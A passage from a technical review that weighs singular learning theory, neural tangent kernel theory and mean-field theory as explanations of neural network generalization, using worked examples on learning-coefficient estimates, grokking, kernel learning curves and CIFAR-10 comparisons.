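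Murfet said he had met people who believed the theory had already settled why neural networks generalize, and that Skalse had fairly criticized how its proponents presented it. Murfet and Skalse both saw more promise in using the theory to study abrupt changes during training. The stronger claim still appears in popular summaries. For example, FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, introduces the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* by saying that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

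### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Whether λ goes with simplicity or test error in real networks is partly an empirical question, and the evidence comes from the estimate λ̂. The usual method, from Lau and colleagues, measures how quickly the training loss rises as the weights wander away from a trained solution w*:

1. Start at w* and take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of training examples.
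2. Add a weak pull back towards w* and some random noise, so that the weights keep moving but stay nearby.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and average the training loss along the way.
4. Subtract the training loss at w* and multiply the difference by n/log n.

With n = 10,000 examples, n/log n is about 1,086. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.01 above that of the trained network, the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ is 1,086 × 0.01, or about 11.

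A model with one weight w and excess loss w^(2k) shows why this works. If w is sampled with probability proportional to e^(−t·w^(2k)), the average of t·w^(2k) is exactly 1/(2k), which is the learning coefficient. The method sets t = n/log n because the average loss then matches the leading terms of the free energy.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where theory gives the true λ. It was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also applied it to image networks and transformer language models, but nobody knows the true λ for those models.

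The estimator can return values well below the true λ even in simple models. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used 500 examples with inputs between −1 and 1 to fit polynomials of degrees from 1 to about 1,000. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, but the estimates were lower. The likely reason is that 500 examples cannot determine the 1,001 coefficients of a degree-1,000 polynomial. At least 501 directions in parameter space then leave the training loss exactly unchanged, and the estimator treats them as free. So λ̂ partly depends on how many coefficients the training data can determine. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to singularities created by the limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a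 whole interval, so the limited range does not make the model singular.

### Training settings and test accuracy

Lau and colleagues also compared λ̂ with test accuracy. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied one setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all gave a lower λ̂ and a higher test accuracy. Because the training loss fell to zero in most runs, it could not distinguish the settings as λ̂ did. A penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂.

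This is the most direct evidence that a lower λ̂ goes with a lower test error, but it comes from a single architecture and dataset. The changes in settings may also affect test accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to λ. Lau and colleagues note that the values for ResNet18 can't be calibrated and are only useful for comparing models that share most of their set-up.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is a convenient test because researchers can tell what the network has learned. The network takes two whole numbers below p and must output their sum modulo p, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by p. It can memorize the sums in the training set or learn a rule that works for every pair of numbers.

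*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a hackathon project, estimated λ̂ for networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons, averaging five runs for each prime p. In networks that had learned the rule for modular addition, λ̂ grew in proportion to p, as theory predicts, and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. In networks of the same architecture trained on a random table of answers, which they could only memorize, λ̂ grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it was almost exactly the number of memorized entries plus a constant.

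So for this architecture, λ̂ is lower for a target with a short rule than for a patternless table, which supports the correlation that Carroll and Skalse expected. However, the two groups of networks had different targets, and no learner could generalize on the random table. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of two solutions to the same problem will have the lower test error. The two groups' ranges of p also barely overlapped, because the memorizing networks converged well only for small tables.

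The estimate was less sensitive to the number of circuits a network learned. Networks for the largest prime learned between four and seven separate circuits for the addition, yet their values of λ̂ were within about 10 per cent of each other.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. If the memorizing solution has a higher λ than the generalizing one and both fit the data equally well, the posterior will favour the generalizing one when the number of training examples, n, is large. This does not predict when the jump will happen, because n stays fixed while training continues.

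In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network of width 1,024 on addition modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. They estimated the learning coefficient, λ̂, from the training data alone. On average, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples climbed sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed.

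They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of the loss's total curvature. It followed λ̂ closely through the transition, and both peaked before the network generalized. After that, λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. The two therefore measure different things, but during the transition λ̂ was little better than the simpler trace as an early sign of generalization.

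Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not establish that the generalizing solution has the lower learning coefficient, as the theory's account of grokking requires. With hidden width K, they give λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for a generic generalizing solution and at most pK/2 for the memorizing one. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the generalizing solution's coefficient is 80,896 and the memorizing solution's is at most 27,136. These figures are hard to compare because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out its weights. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalizing solution using fewer distinct neurons would have a lower coefficient. It would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 neurons to get below 27,136.

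These values also show that the experiment is far from the large-n limit. The whole addition table has only 2,809 entries, so if λ is anywhere near 80,000, the λ/n law can't predict the network's error.

Lakkapragada tried to relate λ̂ to how long grokking takes, using a law from chemistry in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks, each on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 53, and only 168 grokked. Among these, the time to grok varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that go through several abrupt changes, even the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada detected the changes.

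In all of these experiments, λ̂ changed with generalization but did not predict it. Lakkapragada's free-energy change requires an estimate from after the network has grokked, so it could not have forecast when grokking would happen. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ̂ followed the validation loss during training, but a reader of their post could not tell from the λ̂ curve where generalization began, and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the curve's shape. The early peak that Cullen and colleagues found could be used to make a real forecast, by fixing a rule for recognizing the peak in some runs and then using it to predict the jump in new ones. The theory did correctly predict some properties of λ̂ itself, such as its growth in proportion to p.

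### Comparing different networks

The evidence is least favourable when the networks being compared differ in design. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width eventually generalized. A wider network can therefore have a much higher λ̂ than a narrow one and still learn the same rule.

Lakkapragada reports a case in which a network that memorized its training examples had a lower λ̂ than a model that generalized. Both were trained to fit a sinusoidal function. The memorizing model was a wide ReLU network, and the generalizing one was a linear model built from sines and cosines. Lakkapragada attributes the ReLU network's lower λ̂ to its large number of singularities. The linear model had fewer redundant weights, but its sines and cosines were the right functions for the task.

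## Neural tangent kernel theory and the learning curves it predicts

Neural tangent kernel theory treats a very wide network as a linear model, like Lakkapragada's model of sines and cosines, except that its features come from the network's architecture and random starting weights. Training changes only how much of each feature the model uses, so the test error is simple enough to calculate.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

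Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved the main results about it. The derivation for a network with one output begins with an approximation. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although not in x. The entries of ∇f(x; w₀) are the fixed features.

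Now take the loss (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights move at the rate −(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Multiplying this by ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output at x moves:

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) is the neural tangent kernel, not the excess loss K(w) of the earlier sections. The equation holds exactly for any network, but K generally changes during training.

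If K stays fixed, the equation is linear and one can solve it. The errors on the training examples decay exponentially, and at the end of training

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · M⁻¹(y − f₀).

M is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f₀ is the network's output before training. The formula is kernel regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the errors of f₀. Because f₀ is random, different starts give different trained networks. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) points out that one can sample trained networks from this formula just by sampling f₀. The learning-curve formulas below assume that f₀ is zero.

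### When the kernel stays fixed

A small model shows why the kernel changes less during training when a network is wider. The model is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣbᵣx, with m pairs of weights. Its kernel is K(x, x′) = q·x·x′, where q is the average of aᵣ² + bᵣ² over the pairs. Gradient flow keeps q² − 4f(1)²/m constant. If q starts at 2 and training moves the output at x = 1 from 0 to 1, then q ends at √(4 + 4/m). The kernel therefore grows by 41 per cent with one pair of weights, but by only 0.5 per cent with 100 pairs, since each pair then has to move only slightly.

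Increasing the width does not keep the kernel fixed unless the scaling is also right. With a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m in front of the sum, the kernel grows by 41 per cent at every width.

Jacot and colleagues drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and divided each layer's sums by the square root of the number of units feeding it. They proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a limit and stays there during training. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, call this regime, in which the weights barely move, lazy training.

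The original proof required smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. The review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a later result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If such a network is suitably initialized and wide enough, then with high probability its prediction stays within any chosen tolerance of the kernel's at every input throughout training.

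The limiting kernel often has an explicit formula. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, Bietti and Mairal give

K = [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / π,

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. K is 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. If the network starts at zero and trains on one example with the answer 1, it therefore predicts 0.47 for an input 60 degrees away and 0.16 for one at a right angle. Only the angle matters, so rotating all the inputs together changes nothing. Fully connected networks of any depth have rotation-invariant kernels like this one. Convolutional networks have different kernels, which compare images patch by patch.

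### The learning-curve formula

To get from a kernel to a test error, one also needs the distribution of the inputs. Together they determine a set of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, called eigenfunctions or modes, each with an eigenvalue ηᵢ:

K(x, x′) = Σ ηᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

Each mode has a mean square of 1 over the inputs, and the average product of any two different modes is zero. The target function is a sum Σ vᵢφᵢ, where vᵢ is the amount of mode φᵢ it contains. The kernel makes modes with large eigenvalues easy to learn. With plentiful data, the unlearned part of mode i shrinks with training time t as e^(−ηᵢt).

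Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used a method from statistical physics to derive the average test error over training sets of n examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave a simpler derivation and an equivalent formula. For training to zero error on the examples, the calculation is as follows:

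1. Find the number κ that solves n = Σ ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ).
2. The learner recovers a fraction Lᵢ = ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ) of mode i, on average.
3. The overfitting factor is A = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).
4. If the answers contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new data, less that noise, is A · (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²) − σ².

The first step finds the threshold κ, which determines how much of each mode the learner recovers from n examples. The learner recovers modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and modes with eigenvalues far below it hardly at all. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the recovered fractions always sum to exactly n, so a kernel that is better for some modes must be worse for others. Their paper does not prove the error formula itself. The formula assumes that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones does not change the result, and experiments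 support this assumption.

### A thousand modes and fifty examples

Suppose a kernel has 10 modes with η = 1 and 990 modes with η = 0.001, and there is no noise. With 50 examples, κ is about 0.0236, and the learner recovers 97.7 per cent of each strong mode and 4.1 per cent of each weak one. The strong modes take 9.8 of the 50 units, and the other 40.2 are spread across the 990 weak modes. The overfitting factor is 1.29.

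The table gives the error for a target of mean square 1 that lies entirely in the strong modes or entirely in the weak ones.

| Examples | κ | Overfitting factor | Error, strong modes | Error, weak modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 2.14 |
| 50 | 0.0236 | 1.29 | 0.0007 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 0.0042 | 1.30 | 0.00002 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 2.02 | 0.000002 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 10.0 | below 0.000001 | 0.10 |

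With no data, the model always outputs zero and has an error of 1. Training on 50 examples makes the error larger than that when the target is in the weak modes. This happens because, on a small training set, a weak mode closely resembles some mixture of strong ones. The learner fits the target with that mixture, which is wrong on other inputs.

We can now compare two architectures before training either. Suppose a second architecture has the same 1,000 modes, but all with equal eigenvalues. With 50 examples it recovers 5 per cent of every mode, so its error is 0.95 on any target. On a target in the first architecture's strong modes, the first needs 22 examples to bring the error below 0.01, while the second needs more than 990. On a target in the first's weak modes, the second has slightly lower error at 50 examples. Neither architecture is better in general, but we can use the formula to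 calculate which has the lower error on a given target, and by how much.

These two architectures have the same learning coefficient, λ = 500, because with Gaussian noise in the answers both are regular models with 1,000 weights. The eigenvalues affect only the constant in front of the volume formula. The law λ/n applies when n is far above 1,000. The kernel formula agrees with it there, since A tends to n/(n − 1,000) and both architectures have an error of 500/(n − 1,000), or about 500/n, in units of log loss. The kernel formula also covers the range below 1,000 examples, where the choice of architecture has nearly all of its effect.

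When the data are noisy, adding examples can increase the test error. If σ² = 0.1, the error for a target in the strong modes is 0.03 with 50 examples but 0.90 with 900, because the overfitting factor multiplies the noise. This is double descent, a peak in the test error when the number of examples is close to the number of modes the model can fit. A ridge penalty on large functions removes the peak. It adds a term δ/κ to the right-hand side of the budget equation, where δ is the penalty's strength, and so keeps κ from falling too low. With δ = 8, the error at 900 examples drops to 0.002. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

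### How well the formula matches real data

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on two tasks from the MNIST set of handwritten digits, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using the kernel of a two-layer network. The measured learning curves closely matched the predicted ones, and the error fell faster for 0s and 1s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in both tasks, so they could not explain this difference, but the target for 0s and 1s had more of its weight in the top modes. The formula was also accurate for another common kernel on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and it predicted the peak in error that appears when the labels are noisy.

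Those experiments used only kernel regression. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. On two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula agreed well with both the kernel and the trained networks. In one experiment that varied the width, the agreement was still good at 20 units per layer. However, the tasks were small, and the experiments did not include convolutional kernels.

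For real images, both groups had to estimate the modes and the target's coefficients numerically from a large sample. Predicting a network's error this way requires no training run, but it can require more labelled examples than training the network would.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed part of this burden for rotation-invariant kernels. They approximate the modes by polynomials in the principal components of the data, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary most. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree k is

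η = cₖ × (the product of the variances of the components in it),

where cₖ depends on the kernel. For example, let two components have variances 1 and 0.1, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. The first component has η = 1, the second has η = 0.1, and their product has η = 0.01. The architecture supplies the numbers cₖ, the images supply the variances, and the labels supply the target's coefficients.

With this approximation they predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m (several million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10), images of house numbers and ImageNet, without building a kernel matrix. They proved the approximation only for Gaussian data, in two limits. In practice it worked better on complex images than on simple ones such as MNIST, and it was worse still on tabular data. MNIST and tabular data both have distributions that are further from Gaussian. The same eigenvalues also predicted how long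 three-layer networks outside the lazy regime took to learn different polynomials, so the order in which functions become learnable may stay the same when the features change. The method covers only rotation-invariant kernels, so it cannot compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one.

### Convolutional kernels on CIFAR-10

One can compare these architectures by running kernel regression with each one's kernel. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact method for computing the tangent kernel of a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, regression with this kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier pure kernel methods and 6 points less accurate than the corresponding network trained without extras such as batch normalization.

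Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, scaled this up much further by spreading the computation over many machines. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images and compared their results with published ones for trained networks. This appears to be the latest broad comparison of its kind. The accuracies are now dated, but the differences between kernels and networks of the same type are still informative.

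| Architecture | Kernel, test accuracy (%) | Trained network, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, with pooling (ten-layer "Myrtle" network) | 91.2 | 96.0 |

The kernels rank the architectures in the same order as the trained networks. Both columns rise by 27 points from the first row to the last. A kernel that learns no features therefore has most of this convolutional design's advantage on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the network results come from other papers with different augmentation and tuning.

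The remaining gap is about 5 points in each row. For the Myrtle network, the kernel's error rate is 8.8 per cent, more than twice the network's 4.0. Training settings account for some of the gap in the other rows. With a small learning rate and no penalty on large weights, which is closer to what the kernel describes, the fully connected network reached 65.3 per cent accuracy and the convolutional network without pooling reached 83.9.

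Adlam and colleagues trained kernels on up to five million images from CIFAR-5m and found that the error fell as a power law in the number of examples, with a steeper decline for the convolutional kernels than for the fully connected one. On one benchmark, which involves predicting the biological activity of small molecules, their kernels beat comparable finite-width networks but not the best methods.

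These accuracies come from running kernel regression on labelled images, not from the learning-curve formula. Computing the Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours on a GPU, compared with less than a minute for a simple standard kernel.

### What a fixed kernel cannot do

A fixed kernel cannot learn which features matter for the task. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a pure cubic function of a single direction. Specifying that direction takes only 100 numbers, but a rotation-invariant kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all 171,600 independent cubic functions on the sphere. These functions share the budget equally, so the learner recovers at most n/171,600 of the target from n examples. With 17,160 examples that is at most a tenth, so the error is at least 0.9², or 0.81. This bound follows from the exact budget theorem and does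 not depend on the Gaussian assumption.

A learner that could discover the direction would have a much easier problem, and trained networks provably need far fewer examples than kernels on some targets of this kind. Parity, which is whether an even or odd number of the inputs are "on", is even harder for a fixed kernel. Simon, Dickens and colleagues showed that any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to reach an error of ε on the parity of d on–off inputs, when d is odd. For 21 inputs and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples. Parity is also hard for other common learning algorithms, so this result alone does not show that networks do better.

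The kernels of real networks change during training. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under many different settings and tracked the tangent kernel and the kernels formed by each layer's outputs. The tangent kernel became more closely aligned with the labels as training progressed, meaning that inputs with the same label became more similar under it. After training, deeper layers had better-aligned kernels. But strong alignment did not guarantee good predictions: one network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images but only 75.2 per cent test accuracy, while the best network reached 94.7 per cent.

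### Kernels taken after training

One response to the changing kernel is to keep kernel regression but compute the kernel from the trained weights. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, compared this "after-kernel" with the network it came from. They used 1,000 training examples from MNIST or Higgs, a particle physics dataset, and networks with 32 to 128 units per layer. They also tried an artificial target that depends on one direction in ten dimensions. Kernel regression with the after-kernel often matched or beat the network, in line with several earlier papers.

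They then trained the kernel directly by adjusting the network's weights to lower KARE instead of the training loss. KARE estimates a kernel's test error from the training data alone. The resulting kernel predicted better than both the network and the after-kernel in their tests, though its advantage depended on a well-chosen ridge penalty.

These results suggest that a network's final kernel contains much of what the network learns. They explain less about generalization than the original theory does, because the network or the kernel must first be trained. For example, the kernel that needs the fewest examples to learn a target f* is K(x, x′) = f*(x)f*(x′). Its only mode is the target itself, so kernel regression recovers f* exactly from one example, provided that f* is nonzero at that example and the label has no noise. But constructing this kernel requires already knowing the target.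 How training on a limited set of examples produces an after-kernel whose top modes match the target on new data is still an open question.

The learning-curve formula cannot be used to answer that question because it averages over training sets while holding the kernel fixed. An after-kernel depends on the training labels and would differ for another training set. Even when kernel regression with an after-kernel reproduces the network's predictions, the formula cannot be used to calculate in advance how many examples the network will need.

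## Fixed and learned features in wide networks

Singular learning theory does not assume a fixed kernel, so it applies both to a network with fixed features and to the same network when it learns its features. With fixed features, the learning coefficient is half the number of independent features. Learning the features can lower the coefficient even though it adds weights, but this result holds only when there are far more examples than weights. With fewer examples, a different theory of wide networks applies.

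### The learning coefficient of a linearized network

A linearized network is the linear approximation that underlies the neural tangent kernel. Suppose that some setting of its weights gives the true function. The excess loss is then exactly quadratic in the weights. It rises in r directions and is flat in the others, where r is the rank of the features, meaning how many of them are linearly independent. The nearly optimal volume shrinks as in a regular model with r weights, so

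λ = r/2, with m = 1.

If the linearized network has more weights than independent features, some weight changes have no effect and the model counts as singular. But the directions of these changes are the same at every weight setting, so removing them leaves a regular model with r weights and the same functions. In this sense the linearized network is regular in function space, and λ is the same for every target it can express.

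Linearizing the linear network with six inputs, six hidden units and six outputs removes its advantage on low-rank targets. From a typical random start, small weight changes can move all 36 entries of the input–output matrix independently, so the linearized network has λ = 18 for every target. The original network has a lower λ when the true matrix has rank 4 or less, and its λ falls to 13.5 when that matrix is zero.

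In an infinitely wide network, r is usually infinite, so there is no finite λ. The kernel learning-curve formula still gives a finite error because it weights each feature by its eigenvalue.

### Freezing or training the first layer

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, compares two ways of training the network

f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h · x),

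which has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the answers are pure noise of variance 1, so the true function is zero. One Bayesian learner draws the first-layer weights b at random, freezes them and learns only a. The other learns both layers. All weights have a standard normal prior.

The first result holds for any data and any model whose weights split into two groups in this way:

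F(frozen) ≥ F(trained),

where F(frozen) is an average over draws of b. The probability that the fully trained model gives to the data is the average of the probabilities that the frozen models give. Suppose that there are two equally likely draws of b, and that they give the data probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The average of their free energies is 4.6, but the free energy of the average probability is only 3.0. The generalization errors have the same order if the gap between the free energies never shrinks as examples arrive.

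For the frozen network, each output has H features of its own, so λ = HN/2 and the error is HN/(2n). For the trained network, Watanabe proves the upper bound

α(M) · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)) / n, where α(M) = (M/2) · (2/(M−1)!)^(1/(M+1)).

The factor α(M) is 0.71 for one input and tends to about 1.36 as M grows. Because the exponent of H is below 1, the advantage of training increases with width. For one input and one output, the coefficient is known exactly. With 100 hidden units it is 5, compared with 50 for the frozen network.

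For M = N = 100 and H = 10,000, Watanabe gives errors of 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most 13,737/n for the trained one. The second figure is lower than the proof supports at this width. To see why, suppose that every first-layer weight is about n^(−1/6).

1. The prior probability of such small weights is about n^(−HM/6), which adds (HM/6) log n to the free energy.
2. Since tanh(u) ≈ u − u³/3, each hidden unit is nearly linear. The cubic part has a squared size of about 1/n, which is too small for n examples to detect.
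3. The data therefore constrain only the linear part, which has MN entries. They fix each entry to a precision of n^(−1/2), and so fix the matching combination of second-layer weights to n^(−1/3). This adds (MN/3) log n.

So λ is at most HM/6 + MN/3, which is 170,000 here. The proof also works with other powers of n, but −1/6 gives the lowest bound for this network. The formula with α(M) assumes a hidden layer wide enough for terms of very high order to matter. With 100 inputs, the cubic terms alone number 171,700, so 10,000 hidden units are far too few.

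| Version of the network | Weights learned | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers, linearized at a random start | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First layer frozen | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Both layers trained | 2,000,000 | at most 170,000 |

The first row corresponds to the full neural tangent kernel, which also has a feature for each first-layer weight. Freezing the first layer gives a simpler model with half as many features.

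Training still gives the better result in this example, but by a factor of about three instead of 36. The bound's advantage also depends on having enough outputs. Watanabe notes that the bound is no better than the frozen result when N = 1 and M is large. At realistic widths it improves on the frozen result only if M is less than about 3N, and an image classifier usually has far more inputs than outputs. The true λ could be lower than the bound.

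The zero target is also the case most favourable to the trained network, because every hidden unit is redundant. A more complicated target needs some of the units, and Watanabe does not calculate the estimation error for those units. Andrew Barron showed earlier that learning the features greatly reduces the approximation error for a suitably smooth target.

The theorem assumes that n is far larger than H, but even that may not be enough for every weight to count fully. A frozen feature with eigenvalue ν counts as only nν/(nν + 1) of a weight. For example, the frozen units tanh(0.5x) and tanh(0.6x) are so similar that the smaller eigenvalue is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Although H is only 2, the feature with that eigenvalue counts as half a weight only when n reaches roughly 300,000 examples.

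### A gap proved without singularities

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) also found an advantage for learned features, at sample sizes closer to those people use. They constructed a classification problem in which only two of the M inputs matter. If the label is +1, the first input is ±1 and the second is 0. If the label is −1, the first is 0 and the second is ±1. The remaining inputs are random signs.

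Four ReLU units can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which equals the label. Wei and colleagues proved that the two-layer network that minimizes a lightly penalized loss has an error rate of at most a constant times √(M/n), so a number of examples proportional to M is enough. The error rate of a predictor built from the network's tangent kernel stays above a positive constant until the number of examples is of order M². With M = 1,000 inputs, and ignoring constants, the network needs about a thousand examples and the kernel predictor about a million.

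The label also equals x₁² − x₂², so only two of the roughly M²/2 products of two inputs matter, and the kernel cannot single them out. It can fit a small training set by combining many uninformative features, but those combinations fail on new data. The trained network can instead align its hidden units with the first two inputs.

The proof relies on the margin, not λ. The margin measures how widely a network separates the classes relative to the size of its weights. The result applies to the network with the lowest penalized loss, which gradient descent might not find. Wei and colleagues show that a noisy version of gradient descent gets close to the lowest loss in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks and under smoothness conditions that ReLUs do not quite meet.

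### Mean-field theory

An infinitely wide network can also learn features if its scaling allows it, and Simon and colleagues note that this is now widely accepted. In the small product model of the previous section, replacing the factor 1/√m with 1/m made the kernel grow by 41 per cent at every width. The 1/m factor gives mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units and each unit's weights must move substantially to change the output.

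Mean-field theory describes the probability distribution of a typical unit's weights instead of tracking every unit. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use it for Bayesian learning. In a network with one output, a unit has input weights w with probability proportional to e^(−S(w)), where

S(w) = |w|²/(2s²) − (c/H) · (Σ t(xᵢ) φ(w · xᵢ))².

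The first term comes from the prior. In the second, t(xᵢ) is the network's remaining error on example i, φ is the activation function and c is a constant. This term makes weights more likely if the unit's output correlates with the remaining errors. But the errors depend on what the units have learned, so the solution has to be self-consistent:

1. Assume a set of remaining errors.
2. Use the formula to find the distribution of a unit's weights.
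3. Average over that distribution to get a kernel, and do kernel regression with it.
4. Adjust the assumed errors until they match the errors of that regression.

If the second term of S is negligible, the units keep their prior distribution and the kernel stays fixed.

Rubin and colleagues applied this to a target that is a cubic function of a single direction in the inputs, the kind of target that a rotation-invariant kernel learns slowly. They found an abrupt transition controlled by

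u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴MH),

where σ² is the noise variance and σₐ² sets the size of the second-layer weights. When u is below a threshold, which is about 30 in their main example, every unit's weights fluctuate around zero along the target direction. Above it, some units align with the target. With still more data they all do. If the other settings stay the same, quadrupling the width doubles the number of examples needed to reach the threshold.

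For modular addition, they reduced the problem to an equation in one unknown and located the transition analytically. Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026) point out in *mean field sequence an introduction* that the wave-like features researchers had found by reverse-engineering trained networks follow directly from this calculation. Experiments closely matched the predictions. However, the calculation replaces sums over training examples with integrals, which removes the gap between training and test performance. It therefore predicts test error less directly than it predicts when features form.

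Mean-field predictions depend heavily on the choice of approximation. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) derived a different mean-field theory that reduces to kernel regression at infinite width and predicts a transition only at finite width. It roughly predicted when the transition would occur but greatly underestimated how much generalization improved afterwards. The theory matched the measured learning curves once they added a mechanism by which units give increasing weight to the useful inputs.

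### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that singularities explain what people measure in real networks. One reason is that an exact singularity usually disappears if the true loss differs even slightly from the idealized singular loss, and the limiting λ then becomes that of a regular model.

For example, in the model f(x) = w²x, if the true function is zero, the excess loss behaves like w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the true function is 0.01x, the solutions are w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, and the excess loss is approximately quadratic around each, so λ = 1/2. But the excess loss at w = 0 is only about 0.0001, so with far fewer than 10,000 examples the learner still behaves as if λ were 1/4. A near-singularity can therefore affect learning from finite data even when it has no effect in the infinite-data limit.

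Symmetries built into the architecture do survive such perturbations. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Vaintrob considers the effects of these symmetries small compared with what experiments measure. In a ReLU network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, the symmetries remove 10,000 of 2 million directions, or 0.5 per cent. In episode 31 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Murfet likewise called these generic symmetries boring and said that other degeneracies make the theory interesting.

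The number of weights is the more serious difficulty. Watanabe's formulas describe a fixed model as n grows, and Vaintrob argues that in the worst case n must be exponential in some power of the number of weights before they are guaranteed to apply. In that case, the claim that the theory is mathematically correct is "true but boring". Vaintrob adds that large systems often reach their limiting behavior much sooner than in the worst case, so one has to look at examples.

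One example is the mean-field solution for modular addition. To first order, each unit's input weights are drawn independently from a learned distribution, and each unit adds a fixed amount to the free energy. That amount is an integral over the distribution and need not be rational, whereas λ always is. It also depends on more than a small neighbourhood of any one best weight setting. Vaintrob therefore treats the λ̂ measurements on modular addition as evidence about free energy in general, not as confirmation of the singular theory. The mean-field result describes a different range of n from Watanabe's theorems, so it does not contradict them.

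The other example is learning a matrix as the product of two matrices. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Vaintrob reports that most singular values of trained weight matrices roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. None of them is exactly zero, so a singular description requires a cut-off below which they are treated as zero.

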